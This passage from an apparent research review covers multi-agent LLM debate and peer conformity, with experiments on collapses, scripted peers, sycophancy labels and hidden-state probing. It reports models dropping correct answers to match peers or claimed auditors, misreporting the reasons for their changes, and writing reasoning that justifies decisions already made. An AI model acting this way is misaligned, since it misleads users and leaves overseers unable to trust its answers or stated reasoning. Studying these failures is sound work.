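The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, and the tests were GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard. GSM-Hard takes school word problems and replaces their numbers with large, unusual ones. MMLU-Hard draws on five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard questions, and every other combination of model and test used 100.

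| Model and test | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

Debate was less accurate than self-correction in all six rows and more accurate than unrelated reasoning in only one. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that debate was significantly less accurate than the better control for Qwen and Ministral on both tests, but not for Llama. The smaller gaps are less certain than the reported margins of error make them look, because each model answered the same questions three times and the margins for 100 questions are as narrow as they would be for 300 different ones.

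A single Qwen agent answering once scored 25.6% on GSM-Hard. Agents that debated scored more than twice as high, but ten copies that never communicated scored slightly higher than the debating agents. Comparing debate only with the single agent would therefore overstate the benefit of discussion.

Qwen's results on MMLU-Hard are the most direct evidence that more agreement can accompany lower accuracy. After debate, an average of 90.1% of the copies gave the group's most common answer, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, but the group was right less often after debate, by six percentage points.

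The worst result in the table came from Ministral's copies debating GSM-Hard questions, and conformity does not account for it. An agent with a right answer lost it by the next round 70% of the time, but the copies did not converge. Their agreement was 42.3%, compared with 55.2% after self-correction, and only 26.5% of them adopted the previous round's most common answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the extra text disrupted the model's reasoning, and its low score with unrelated reasoning is consistent with this. The limit on answer length may also have contributed. On MMLU-Hard, the researchers raised it from 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,024 because agents, especially Ministral's, were failing to answer in the required format, but they kept the lower limit on GSM-Hard. With the higher limit on MMLU-Hard, Ministral's agents lost right answers only 14.8% of the time.

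On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers from one round to the next and changed 6.9% of their right answers to wrong ones, but debate was still less accurate than self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to the vote, which they say discarded the agents' gains. A simpler possibility is that agents working alone corrected even more of their wrong answers.

The researchers also measured how often at least one of the ten copies ended with the right answer. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, this happened on 53.0% of questions, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. On multiple-choice questions, such a gap is weaker evidence that the group failed to use its members' knowledge, because ten independent random guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time.

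Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because each agent had to read the other agents' reasoning. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let a single agent write ten times as much and check its own work, that agent matched or beat the full debate.

### Right majorities lost and wrong ones corrected

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) studied debates among three copies of the same model. They sorted each question by whether the majority was right in the blind round and whether it was right after three rounds of exchange. They call the loss of a right majority a collapse and the repair of a wrong one a correction. In one run with GLM-4.6, accuracy on 200 questions fell from 76.0% to 75.5%, the net result of six collapses and five corrections.

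Their main set contains 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 253 of these ended in collapse. The 6,525 debates between copies of small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) produced 251 collapses and 804 corrections, so debate raised accuracy by about 8.5 points over the blind vote. This is a much better result than Wynn and colleagues obtained with three Llamas.

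Ties account for some of this gain. When three agents give three different answers, Li, Liu and Yuen count the alphabetically first one as the blind majority. That answer is right at most about a third of the time. When it is wrong and the debate settles on the right answer, they record a correction.

In a follow-up, the agents started from the same blind answers and revised them with or without peers, but this time ties counted as undecided. Across 12 settings, revising alone was between 1.4 and 4.8 points less accurate than debate if a tie is scored as a failure. If a tie is instead given the average score of a random pick among the tied answers, revising alone ranged from 1.6 points worse than debate to 0.4 points better. In these tests, peers helped mostly by bringing the group to a single answer.

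R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a small reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, its majority answer was right 472 times both before and after debate. Debate turned 87 right majorities wrong and 42 wrong majorities right, so at least 45 other questions must have gone from a tie to a right majority.

This reduces the conflict with Bertalanič and Fortuna. Ten agents have fewer unresolved splits than three, and Bertalanič and Fortuna broke ties by the agents' stated confidence, so reaching a single answer through debate had less room to improve accuracy. The models, questions and length of the peers' reasoning also differed, and no experiment has varied these one at a time across both designs.

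Newer and larger models lost far fewer correct majorities in Li, Liu and Yuen's debates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.15% of them and Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.46%, though they changed their answers at nearly the same rate. The two OpenAI models lost 1.5% on average and the two Google models 0.3%, while Qwen models ranged from 5% to 48%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini each had one collapse in 200 debates. Debate does little harm at such low rates, but it also has little to correct when models start out right on most questions.

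On 198 harder questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, three copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash had 10 collapses and 47 corrections, a net gain of 37 correct verdicts. Three copies of Mistral Small 4 had 20 collapses and 21 corrections, so their accuracy hardly moved even though about a fifth of the group's verdicts changed between right and wrong.

When models reasoned more, they lost fewer right majorities in debate but also corrected fewer wrong ones. At its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b lost 3.1% of its right majorities on MMLU-Pro and corrected 16.0% of its wrong ones. At the medium setting, it lost 2.2% and corrected 12.2%. Debate raised accuracy from 69.2% to 73.3% at the low setting and from 74.6% to 77.0% at the medium setting. In all eleven tests of reasoning models, debate ended with more right answers than private revision, though in four of them the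 difference could be due to chance. As before, this count treats ties as failures.

### Larger and mixed groups

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested debate more broadly in *M3MAD-Bench*, using 500 questions from each of seven text-only and six visual test sets. On the text sets, they compared a two-round debate among three agents to a majority vote over five separate answers from the same model. Across five models, debate's average accuracy ranged from 0.2 percentage points below the vote's to 1.3 points above it. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, debate averaged 68.7% and the vote 68.2%.

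In *M3MAD-Bench*, Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.6 points over the vote on MMLU-Pro, the test on which Li, Liu and Yuen found large gains for small models. It gained 1.2 points on ordinary MMLU, whereas three Llamas lost 3.8 in Wynn and colleagues' experiment. Llama's MMLU scores when working alone also differed, at 71.8% in *M3MAD-Bench* and 55.6% in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, while GPT-4o-mini's were almost identical, at 82.2% and 82.6%. Different question samples are unlikely to produce a 16-point gap for one model and almost none for the other. The prompts and the method of extracting answers are more likely causes, and they may also explain some of the harm that Wynn and colleagues measured in Llama's groups.

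Accuracy depended more on the form of the exchange than on whether the models had one. Another method in the benchmark has one agent argue against the other as a devil's advocate. It averaged 60.1% with GPT-4o-mini, six percentage points below the model answering once on its own.

Li, Duan and colleagues conclude that adding agents generally helps. On MATH, a set of competition problems, groups of two, three, four, five and six Llama agents scored 53.4%, 55.8%, 53.4%, 57.0% and 56.6%. On MathVista, which combines mathematics with images, accuracy rose from 66.6% with two Qwen2.5-VL-7B agents to 70.2% with six, but was only 66.4% with five. With 500 questions, sampling error alone can move a score by about four points in either direction. A vote over five separate Llama answers, without any discussion, scored 56.8% on MATH, compared with 57.0% for five debating Llamas. On MathVista, the vote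 over five answers scored 67.0%, slightly more than five debating agents. The growth in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that debate helps, though it counts against the idea that every additional agent makes a group worse.

The researchers also read 100 failed debates and assigned each a cause. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions, and in another 17, the right answer had come up but the final selection missed it. A correct agent had therefore conformed to a wrong consensus in at most 18, and some of those failed because the discussion had become repetitive or lost its format. These classifications are human judgments, and a sample of failures doesn't show how many wrong answers debate corrected elsewhere.

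Mixing models might help if their errors differ. In *M3MAD-Bench*, groups of different small models averaged 72.9% on three text tests with the standard form of debate. The best groups of identical models also averaged 72.9%, and the worst 63.6%. On three visual tests, the mixed groups averaged 61.9%, and the identical groups ranged from 29.3% to 62.6%. Mixed groups therefore came close to the best identical groups but rarely beat them, which makes mixing useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best.

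*WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit from mixing. Its system adds roles to the debate. "Solvers" answer a visual puzzle, "reflectors" grade and criticise each answer, and another model summarises the criticism and asks the solvers questions for the next round. A statistical procedure then estimates how often each agent errs and weights its contributions accordingly.

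On SMART-840++, a set of 825 computer-generated versions of children's olympiad puzzles, GPT-4.1 scored 17.7% alone and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 18.1%. When copies of a single model filled all the solver and reflector roles, accuracy barely changed, at 18.2% for GPT-4.1 and 17.5% for Sonnet. With both models in both roles, accuracy rose to 26.9%. The weighting explains only part of the rise, because a plain majority vote over the same exchanges scored 24.8%.

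This is the best evidence here that different models can add something that copies of one model can't. However, the single models may have done no better than chance. The puzzles in the original SMART-840 set have five options, so random guessing would score 20% if the new versions do too. Cherian and colleagues also don't report a blind vote by the mixed pair on these puzzles, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on criticism.

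Results on the original SMART-840 puzzles were less impressive. A group of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemma 3 scored 68.1% with the weighting and 63.9% with a plain majority vote. GPT-4.1 alone, sampled repeatedly, scored 63.2%. Nearly all of the group's advantage over its strongest member therefore came from the weighting.

### Stopping the exchange or ranking the peers

Debates turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so a remedy has to reduce these collapses without losing too many corrections. Li, Liu and Yuen tested several rules by replaying saved debates. The simplest rule, which always returns the blind majority, would have prevented all 251 collapses among the small open models, but also all 804 corrections. It would be worth using only if a developer considered a collapse more than three times as bad as a missed correction.

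In 149 of the 253 collapses, the majority first went wrong in the first exchange. This suggests returning the blind answer whenever that exchange changes the majority. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, this rule prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections, a net gain in accuracy of 1.4 points. All the prevented collapses came from four runs with unusually many collapses. In the remaining runs, the rule prevented none and lost seven corrections. A change of majority in the first exchange is a warning sign, but it also precedes corrections.

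Li, Liu and Yuen also tried to identify risky models before any debate. They asked each model the same questions again with increasingly strong counterarguments, sometimes adding that two other agents agreed. Model families that changed their answers more often in this test also lost more correct majorities in debate, with a rank correlation of 0.89 over seven families (1 would mean an identical ranking). The accuracy of the blind vote predicted these losses almost as well without an extra test, with a correlation of 0.82. The researchers also used the test to decide when to stop debates, choosing the settings on some models and applying them to another, but the best rule was never to stop a debate.

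Another option is to show each agent fewer peers. Bertalanič and Fortuna let each copy of Qwen read two others instead of nine. The rate at which agents adopted the previous round's most common answer dropped from 85.5% to 77.2% on MMLU-Hard, but only from 73.4% to 69.4% on GSM-Hard. Debate was no more accurate than self-correction on either test, so two peers were enough to produce most of the effect.

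In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) instead told agents which peers to distrust. Their groups consisted of six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A user asserted a wrong answer to an MMLU question, and each model judged whether the user was correct. The models then read one another's one-word verdicts and could change their own over several rounds.

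The researchers first measured, on separate questions, how often each model agreed with a user's wrong answer even though it had chosen a different one when asked neutrally. They turned these rates into labels from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic" and showed every agent its peers' labels. The final majority was 10.5 points more accurate with the labels than without them. The smallest Llama model gained the most, 22 points. Accuracy declined over the rounds without labels but rose and then levelled off with them.

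The labels also changed which peers the agents followed. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama switched to a peer's verdict, it matched the 8-billion-parameter Llama in 10% of cases, down from 21%, and the Qwen models gained influence. Since the larger Qwen models are probably also more accurate, the labels may have helped partly by pointing agents to the more competent peers. Kasprova and colleagues consider it an advantage that their scores, unlike accuracy scores, don't require an answer key.

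The improvement may not carry over to ordinary debate. The user in this experiment was always wrong, so an agent that rejected every assertion would have scored perfectly. Labels that mention sycophancy could therefore raise accuracy just by making agents more likely to contradict the user. Kasprova and colleagues checked for this by assigning random labels and report that the real ones did better, but the 10.5-point gain is relative to having no labels. They did not test a user who was right, in which case greater resistance would lower accuracy. The agents also exchanged verdicts without reasons, so it is unclear from this experiment whether a model warned about a sycophantic peer would still accept a sound argument from it.

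## Experiments that script or remove the peers

In an open debate, a hard question can make an agent unsure of its answer and also lead its peers to answer wrongly. If agents lose more right answers when their peers disagree, the disagreement may be the cause, or the question's difficulty may explain both. The peers also respond to the agent, so after the first exchange each side's answers partly depend on the other's, and recording more debates doesn't separate these effects.

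Experimenters can write the peers' answers themselves, an idea they took from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s, Asch asked groups of people to judge the lengths of lines. All but one person in each group worked for him and gave the same wrong answer, and the real participant answered after them. People often gave up the right answer to match the group, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues recount in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024).

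A language model receives its peers' answers only as text in its prompt, so experimenters can write those answers themselves without running any other models. They can then repeat the same question while varying the number of peers, whether the peers agree with each other, and whether they are right.

### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built BenchForm, a benchmark with five protocols and 3,299 multiple-choice questions from a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model under test answers after six scripted peers, who name an option but give no reasons.

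| Protocol | Peers on earlier questions | Peers on the scored question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | None |
| Correct Guidance | None | All right |
| Wrong Guidance | None | All wrong |
| Trust | All right | All wrong |
| Doubt | All wrong | All right |

Trust and Doubt put five earlier questions before the scored one, and nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were right.

The conformity rate is the share of questions a model gets right in Raw but wrong under another protocol. For Correct Guidance, it is instead the share of wrong answers that become right. The independence rate is the share of answers right in Raw that stay right under both Trust and Doubt. The table gives conformity rates in percent for the largest model of each family.

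| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

In Doubt the peers hold the right answer, so a model that switches from the right answer to a wrong one has moved away from them. The last column therefore does not measure conformity in the ordinary sense. Moving away may be sensible, because a model has reason to suspect an answer supported by a group that has been wrong five times in a row. It likewise has some reason to follow the peers in Trust, who have been right five times.

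Wrong Guidance is closest to Asch's experiment. Under it, the large models lost 10% to 40% of their right answers, while the small Qwen2-7B lost 95.3%. Under Correct Guidance, Qwen2-7B corrected 98.7% of its wrong answers, so it seems to have followed its peers almost regardless of what they chose.

Weng and colleagues did not have the models answer a second time alone. A model that often changes its answer between runs would therefore have a positive conformity rate even without peers. This inconsistency would also lower its independence rate, and by more, because the model has to be right in three separate runs. This may explain part of the increase in independence with size, from 19.6% for Qwen2-7B to 57.6% for Qwen2-72B.

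With Llama3-70B in the Doubt protocol, reducing the number of peers who agreed from six to three cut the conformity rate from 69.9% to 32.6%. Reducing the number of earlier questions from five to one cut it only to 62.7%. But the peers who disagreed with the majority on the scored question also had the opposite record on the earlier ones, so changing the number who agreed also changed the group's reliability. With Qwen2-72B, one dissenter among the six peers raised the conformity rate in one of the protocols from 30.0% to 39.9%, whereas Asch had found that a single dissenter makes it much easier for people to resist a group.

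Weng and colleagues tried two remedies on these two models. When they replaced the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant with a description of an independent thinker, the independence rate rose from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen, but both models also became less likely to accept a right answer from their peers. When they asked the models to double-check, Llama's independence rate rose to 68.5%, but Qwen lost 45.0% of its right answers in Trust, up from 30.5%, because on reflection it tended to drop its own answer and join the majority.

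Asking the models why they had changed their answers did not reliably reveal peer influence. In a sample of cases where the peers appeared to have swayed the model, Llama3-70B reported being influenced in 160 of 254, and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260.

### The model's confidence and the peers' tone

Zhu and colleagues tested smaller models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B) with one to nine peers. Of the factual questions, they kept only those that the model had answered correctly alone. Llama-3-8B gave fewer correct answers as more peers agreed on a wrong one. Adding peers that gave random answers made little difference, so the drop came from the peers' agreement rather than the longer prompt.

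The models were more likely to conform on questions where they were initially less confident. Llama-3-8B tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects of MMLU. An agent that weighs evidence sensibly would show this pattern, but so would one that is merely unstable. Zhu and colleagues had no run in which the model reconsidered alone, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

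The peers' tone also mattered. "I think it is Kings" moved the models more than the bare word "Kings", and a confident phrasing moved them even more. Hesitant peers had less influence on Gemma2 and Llama-3 but more on Mistral and Qwen2. If hesitation were only a sign of weaker evidence, it should have reduced the peers' influence on all four models.

Models trained to follow instructions conformed less than their base versions, which are trained only to continue text. This result is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' suspicion that training on human feedback makes agents agreeable. However, a base model that reads five lines ending in B may just be continuing the pattern.

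Adding a peer with a different wrong answer to the prompt reduced conformity, most of all in Gemma2 and Llama-3, which had conformed most. Conformity also fell when the list of peers' answers was replaced with one sentence saying that all previous participants had chosen B. That sentence covers the same number of votes but contains the answer only once, so some of the effect of a larger majority may come from seeing the answer repeated.

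In BenchForm and in these experiments, the model reads its peers' answers before giving its own. In a debate, its earlier answer is usually in the prompt, which can greatly affect how often it gives in. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, asked models to complete statements such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", and then had three scripted peers give a wrong city. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B, with a different prompt format, on 90%. When Ni and Zou replaced Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer with "(answer submitted)", its rate rose from 8% to 89%. A conformity rate measured without the model's own answer in the prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in a debate.

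Adding peers did not always increase their influence in this test. Gemma-4-E4B adopted the peers' answer on 25% of questions when there were three peers and on 8% when there were five.

### What is left after subtracting the no-peer changes

Hao and colleagues ran their three matched versions (no peers, peers' answers alone, and answers with reasons) with real peers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, and the researchers followed up 1,040 of those on which the copies disagreed. This gives 5,200 cases, each pairing one agent with one question.

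The cases divide as follows.

| Pattern of response | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Stable in both of those runs, adopted a peer's answer on seeing reasons | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Agents changed their answer in 46.85% of cases after seeing their peers' answers and in 36.98% of cases without seeing them. The simplest estimate of the peers' effect is the difference between these rates, 9.87 percentage points, or about a fifth of the first rate. But the table attributes changes in 18.5% of cases to the peers, nearly twice as much. Cross-tabulating the same cases explains the discrepancy.

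| | Changed with peers' answers | Kept with peers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed alone | 1,342 | 581 |
| Kept alone | 1,094 | 2,183 |

In 1,094 of 5,200 cases, the agent kept its answer when alone but changed it when it saw its peers' answers, and 960 of these changes were to an answer that a peer held. In 581 other cases, the agent changed its answer when alone but kept it when it saw its peers' answers. The net difference is 513 cases, or 9.87% of the total.

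Neither figure is the true number of agents the peers moved. If peers had no effect and agents changed at random, the counts of 1,094 and 581 would be about equal, so some of the 960 adoptions probably happened by chance. Peers may also have redirected some of the 1,342 agents that changed in both runs, since these agents did not always switch to the same answer.

Qwen3-Plus is a more extreme example of the same problem. It changed its answer in 74.1% of cases when alone and in only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so subtracting the first rate from the second would give a peer effect of −26 points. Yet in the roughly 437 cases where it kept its answer when alone, it adopted a peer's answer 169 times. Seeing other answers apparently made the model more likely to keep its answer in some cases and to change it in others.

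The wording of the control also affects the result. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A researcher who chose the milder wording would attribute more of the changes to the peers.

### Why fewer adoptions did not mean more right answers

The 960 adoptions in Hao and colleagues' main experiment included 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. Among the 487 agents that moved only after reading reasons, new errors outnumbered corrections by 166 to 146. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% when they also read their peers' answers and reasons. The majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full exchange corrected 107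 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

Hao and colleagues then tried to prevent harmful adoption. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, using only information from the blind round, such as the agents' confidence and how their votes split. They reran the 20% of cases with the highest predicted risk, adding an instruction to think independently.

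Among those cases, switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points and switches from wrong to right by 2.1 points. The largest fall, 5.5 points, was in switches between two wrong answers, which cannot affect accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The prediction had identified agents that were easily swayed, including some that had wrong answers and needed to change them.

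The same kind of instruction worked well when Hao and colleagues used the answer key to choose the cases. They took agents that had started right and stayed right when alone, and instructed the one-fifth at highest risk to be independent. Harmful adoption fell by 13.6 points and accuracy rose by 14.6 points. Because these agents were already right, almost anything that made them keep their answers would help. A real debate has no answer key for choosing such cases, and the statistical model was much worse at predicting harmful adoption than adoption in general.

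Often, there was also no peer with the right answer to copy. Of the 1,811 cases where an agent started wrong and stayed wrong alone, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% had a majority of correct peers. To measure how much this matters, Hao and colleagues scripted the peers for 250 such agents. With no correct peer among four, 5.6% of the agents ended up right. One correct peer raised this to 14.0%, two to 61.2% and three to 89.2%. They also found that in the unscripted groups, after adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's first answer, wrong agents with a correct peer adopted the right answer about 9 points more often than right agents adopted a wrong one.

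In another scripted test, a single peer gave a wrong answer and the researchers varied what came with it.

| What the peer supplies | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

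The percentages show how often each model took the wrong answer. They are a poor guide to ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had already proved easy to mislead and assigned each model a correct starting answer that was often not its own. Comparisons within each column are more useful. A specific wrong argument was the most persuasive for all three models, while irrelevant text made GPT-4o more likely to give in and DeepSeek less likely.

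### The same answer with no speaker

Hu and Qu tested how six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters respond to an answer that isn't attributed to any speaker. Each model answered a question, read six lines asserting whichever wrong option it had considered most likely, and answered again. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect.

| Text between the two answers | Right answers lost |
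|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| "The answer is C" six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same sentence from six numbered persons ("Person 1" and so on) | 57.4% |
| Named people speaking conversationally | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The six numbered persons account for a loss of 47 percentage points when compared with the request to double-check, but they cause a smaller loss than the sentence without a speaker. Only the expert panel clearly adds to the effect, by 12.9 points.

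The six speakerless lines also corrected errors. When they gave the right answer, 63.1% of wrong answers became right. Paraphrasing the lines hardly changed the harm. When the lines named an option that did not exist, the models lost only 15.2% of their right answers, so the lines had to point to a possible answer to have their full effect. With the options hidden, two of the models lost 75.4% of their right answers after the speakerless lines. But they also lost almost half after a plain request to double-check, so the repeated answer explains less of the loss in that version.

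The averages combine models that responded differently. Attributing the answer to numbered persons was more harmful than giving it in the speakerless text for Llama-3.1-8B (77.8% against 68.6%) and Gemma-2-9B (48.5% against 42.0%), but less harmful for Mistral and all three Qwen models (60.9% against 91.8% for Qwen2.5-7B).

Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models lost 91.6% of their right answers when a single wrong answer had no speaker, compared with 51.3% when one named person gave it. With six lines, the loss fell to 74.7% without speakers and rose to 62.7% with six different people. The number of agreeing voices therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a prompt will change a model's answers.

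Hu and Qu interpret the speakerless effect as the model treating the text as evidence. In support, they found that labelling the sentence an unrelated random string roughly halved its effect, while the effect was at its highest when the sentence was attributed to a retrieved reference. A sentence without a speaker may also carry more authority than one from a stranger, since it could come from whoever wrote the prompt. If so, it is not a neutral baseline, and the 12.9 points that the expert panel adds do not measure all social influence. The experiment still shows that a model can abandon a right answer at these rates without any group to conform to. Hu and Qu read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so the models had no chance to reason before answering, whereas in most debates they would.

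Some social influence seems to remain. Bito and colleagues ran votes with no correct answer, and conformity tended to rise in four of six models when the ballot was public. Making the ballot public does not repeat the peers' choice, so repetition can't explain the difference.

### Newer models told that auditors agree

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all much newer than most models in these experiments. The model has to find an identifier in a computer log by linking three facts scattered among unrelated entries. In every condition, the prompt opens with a wrong identifier, described as an unverified guess. The prompt may also say that named auditors will check the model's work, though no auditor is ever run. If there are at least two auditors, the prompt also says that they have unanimously agreed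 on the wrong identifier.

Each trial also included background text from one of three benchmarks: GAIA (tasks for AI assistants), SWE-bench (software problems) or Multi-Challenge (long conversations). The models did not have to solve the benchmark tasks. The table compares results with no auditors and with two.

| Model and background | Correct | Adopted the wrong identifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% → 43% | 0% → 46% |
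| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% → 23% | 0% → 74% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% → 9% | 0% → 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% → 59% | 2% → 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100% → 83% | 0% → 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% → 59% | 2% → 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52% → 50% | 0% → 0% |

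So newer models are not immune as a group, although one of the three was unaffected. When the prompt contained the wrong identifier but no auditors, models adopted it at most 2% of the time. Shehata and Li conclude that the claimed agreement causes models to adopt it. However, a prompt that reports an agreement also repeats the wrong identifier and presents it as settled. No condition repeated it that way without auditors. Hu and Qu's results suggest that this would be the right control to run.

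A model can also lose accuracy without conforming. With the Multi-Challenge text, mentioning one auditor, who endorsed nothing, cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%, but the model adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of trials. It failed in some other way in most of the rest.

Shehata and Li describe two auditors as a threshold beyond which GPT-5.4 breaks down. They never tested a single auditor who endorsed the wrong identifier, so the change may come from the endorsement rather than the number of auditors. In five of the six comparisons for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, five auditors did less damage than two, though the mix of auditors' names also differed. The order of the names alone had an effect, although it gave no information about the log because no auditor had examined anything. With the GAIA text, GPT-5.4 was right 37% of the time when the prompt listed Claude before GPT, and 61% when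 it listed GPT first.

They also infer that GPT-5.4 sometimes worked out the right identifier but reported the wrong one to please the auditors. Their evidence is that its written reasoning with the SWE-bench text still cited many of the relevant log facts. But the score only counts the facts cited and doesn't measure whether the model worked out the right identifier from them. A model could cite those facts and still be persuaded that the auditors knew better.

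### How scripted peers differ from real ones

Unanimous wrong groups are easy to script but uncommon in practice. Hao and colleagues counted 1,466 cases in which an agent was right in the blind round and stayed right when reconsidering alone. In only 98 of these cases, none of the agent's four peers shared its answer. These agents adopted a wrong answer 68% of the time after seeing their peers' answers, and 96% of the time after also reading the reasons. Agents with three supporters did so only about 6% of the time in either condition. A benchmark that uses only unanimous wrong peers therefore tests models in a situation that is dangerous but rare, at least among copies of GPT-4o. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash rarely disagreed at all, differing on only 141 of the 4,900 questions.

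The experimenter also decides when scripted peers are right or wrong, whereas real peers' errors depend on the question. If peers are usually right when they all disagree with an agent, following them will help more often than it hurts. An experiment that includes only questions the model first answered correctly, and then supplies wrong peers, can measure the harm but not the benefit.

Most scripted peers give no reasons, and the rest give reasons written in advance. They cannot answer an objection, recognize when the tested agent has found a mistake, or change their answers in response. In an open debate, an agent that keeps a right answer may persuade the others in a later round, but none of these experiments can measure how often that happens.

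## What peer messages change inside a model

A flip shows that an agent changed its answer, but not when the change happened, which part of the peers' messages caused it, or whether anything of the old answer remained. Researchers can measure these things more directly in models whose weights are public. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With access to the weights, a researcher can read those probabilities and also the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next.

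Batra and colleagues used both in three open models of 8 to 10 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They split 2,400 questions equally among three categories: knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and safety, which includes requests that a model should refuse. Three copies of one model debated each question for three rounds. The control, which they call "reflection", had no peers.

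### Answers forced before any reasoning

Batra and colleagues cut off an agent's written reasoning at various points, added the words that introduce a final answer, and checked which option letter the model gave the highest probability. At the earliest cut, the agent had read its peers' messages but written nothing of its own. If the most probable letter at that point already matched the answer the agent later wrote, they counted the answer as fixed when the agent read the messages. They left out questions with numerical answers because these have no option letters.

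The table gives the share of changed answers that were already fixed at the earliest cut.

| Model | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

When agents worked alone, most changes of answer emerged as they wrote. After agents had read their peers' messages, about half to two thirds of the changes were in place before they started writing. Batra and colleagues conclude that the reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers often elaborates a decision it has already made. So when a transcript shows an agent reviewing the other solutions and then finding one convincing, the agent may have made its decision before it wrote the review.

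However, a forced answer shows only which answer the model favors, and further reasoning could still reverse it. Such reversals look rare among agents that kept their answer, whose forced and written answers matched 97% to 99% of the time, though that sample includes agents whose peers already agreed with them. On policy questions and moral dilemmas, Qwen's forced answers changed 15 to 20 percentage points more often than its written ones, which suggests that writing out reasons led some agents to return to their original answers.

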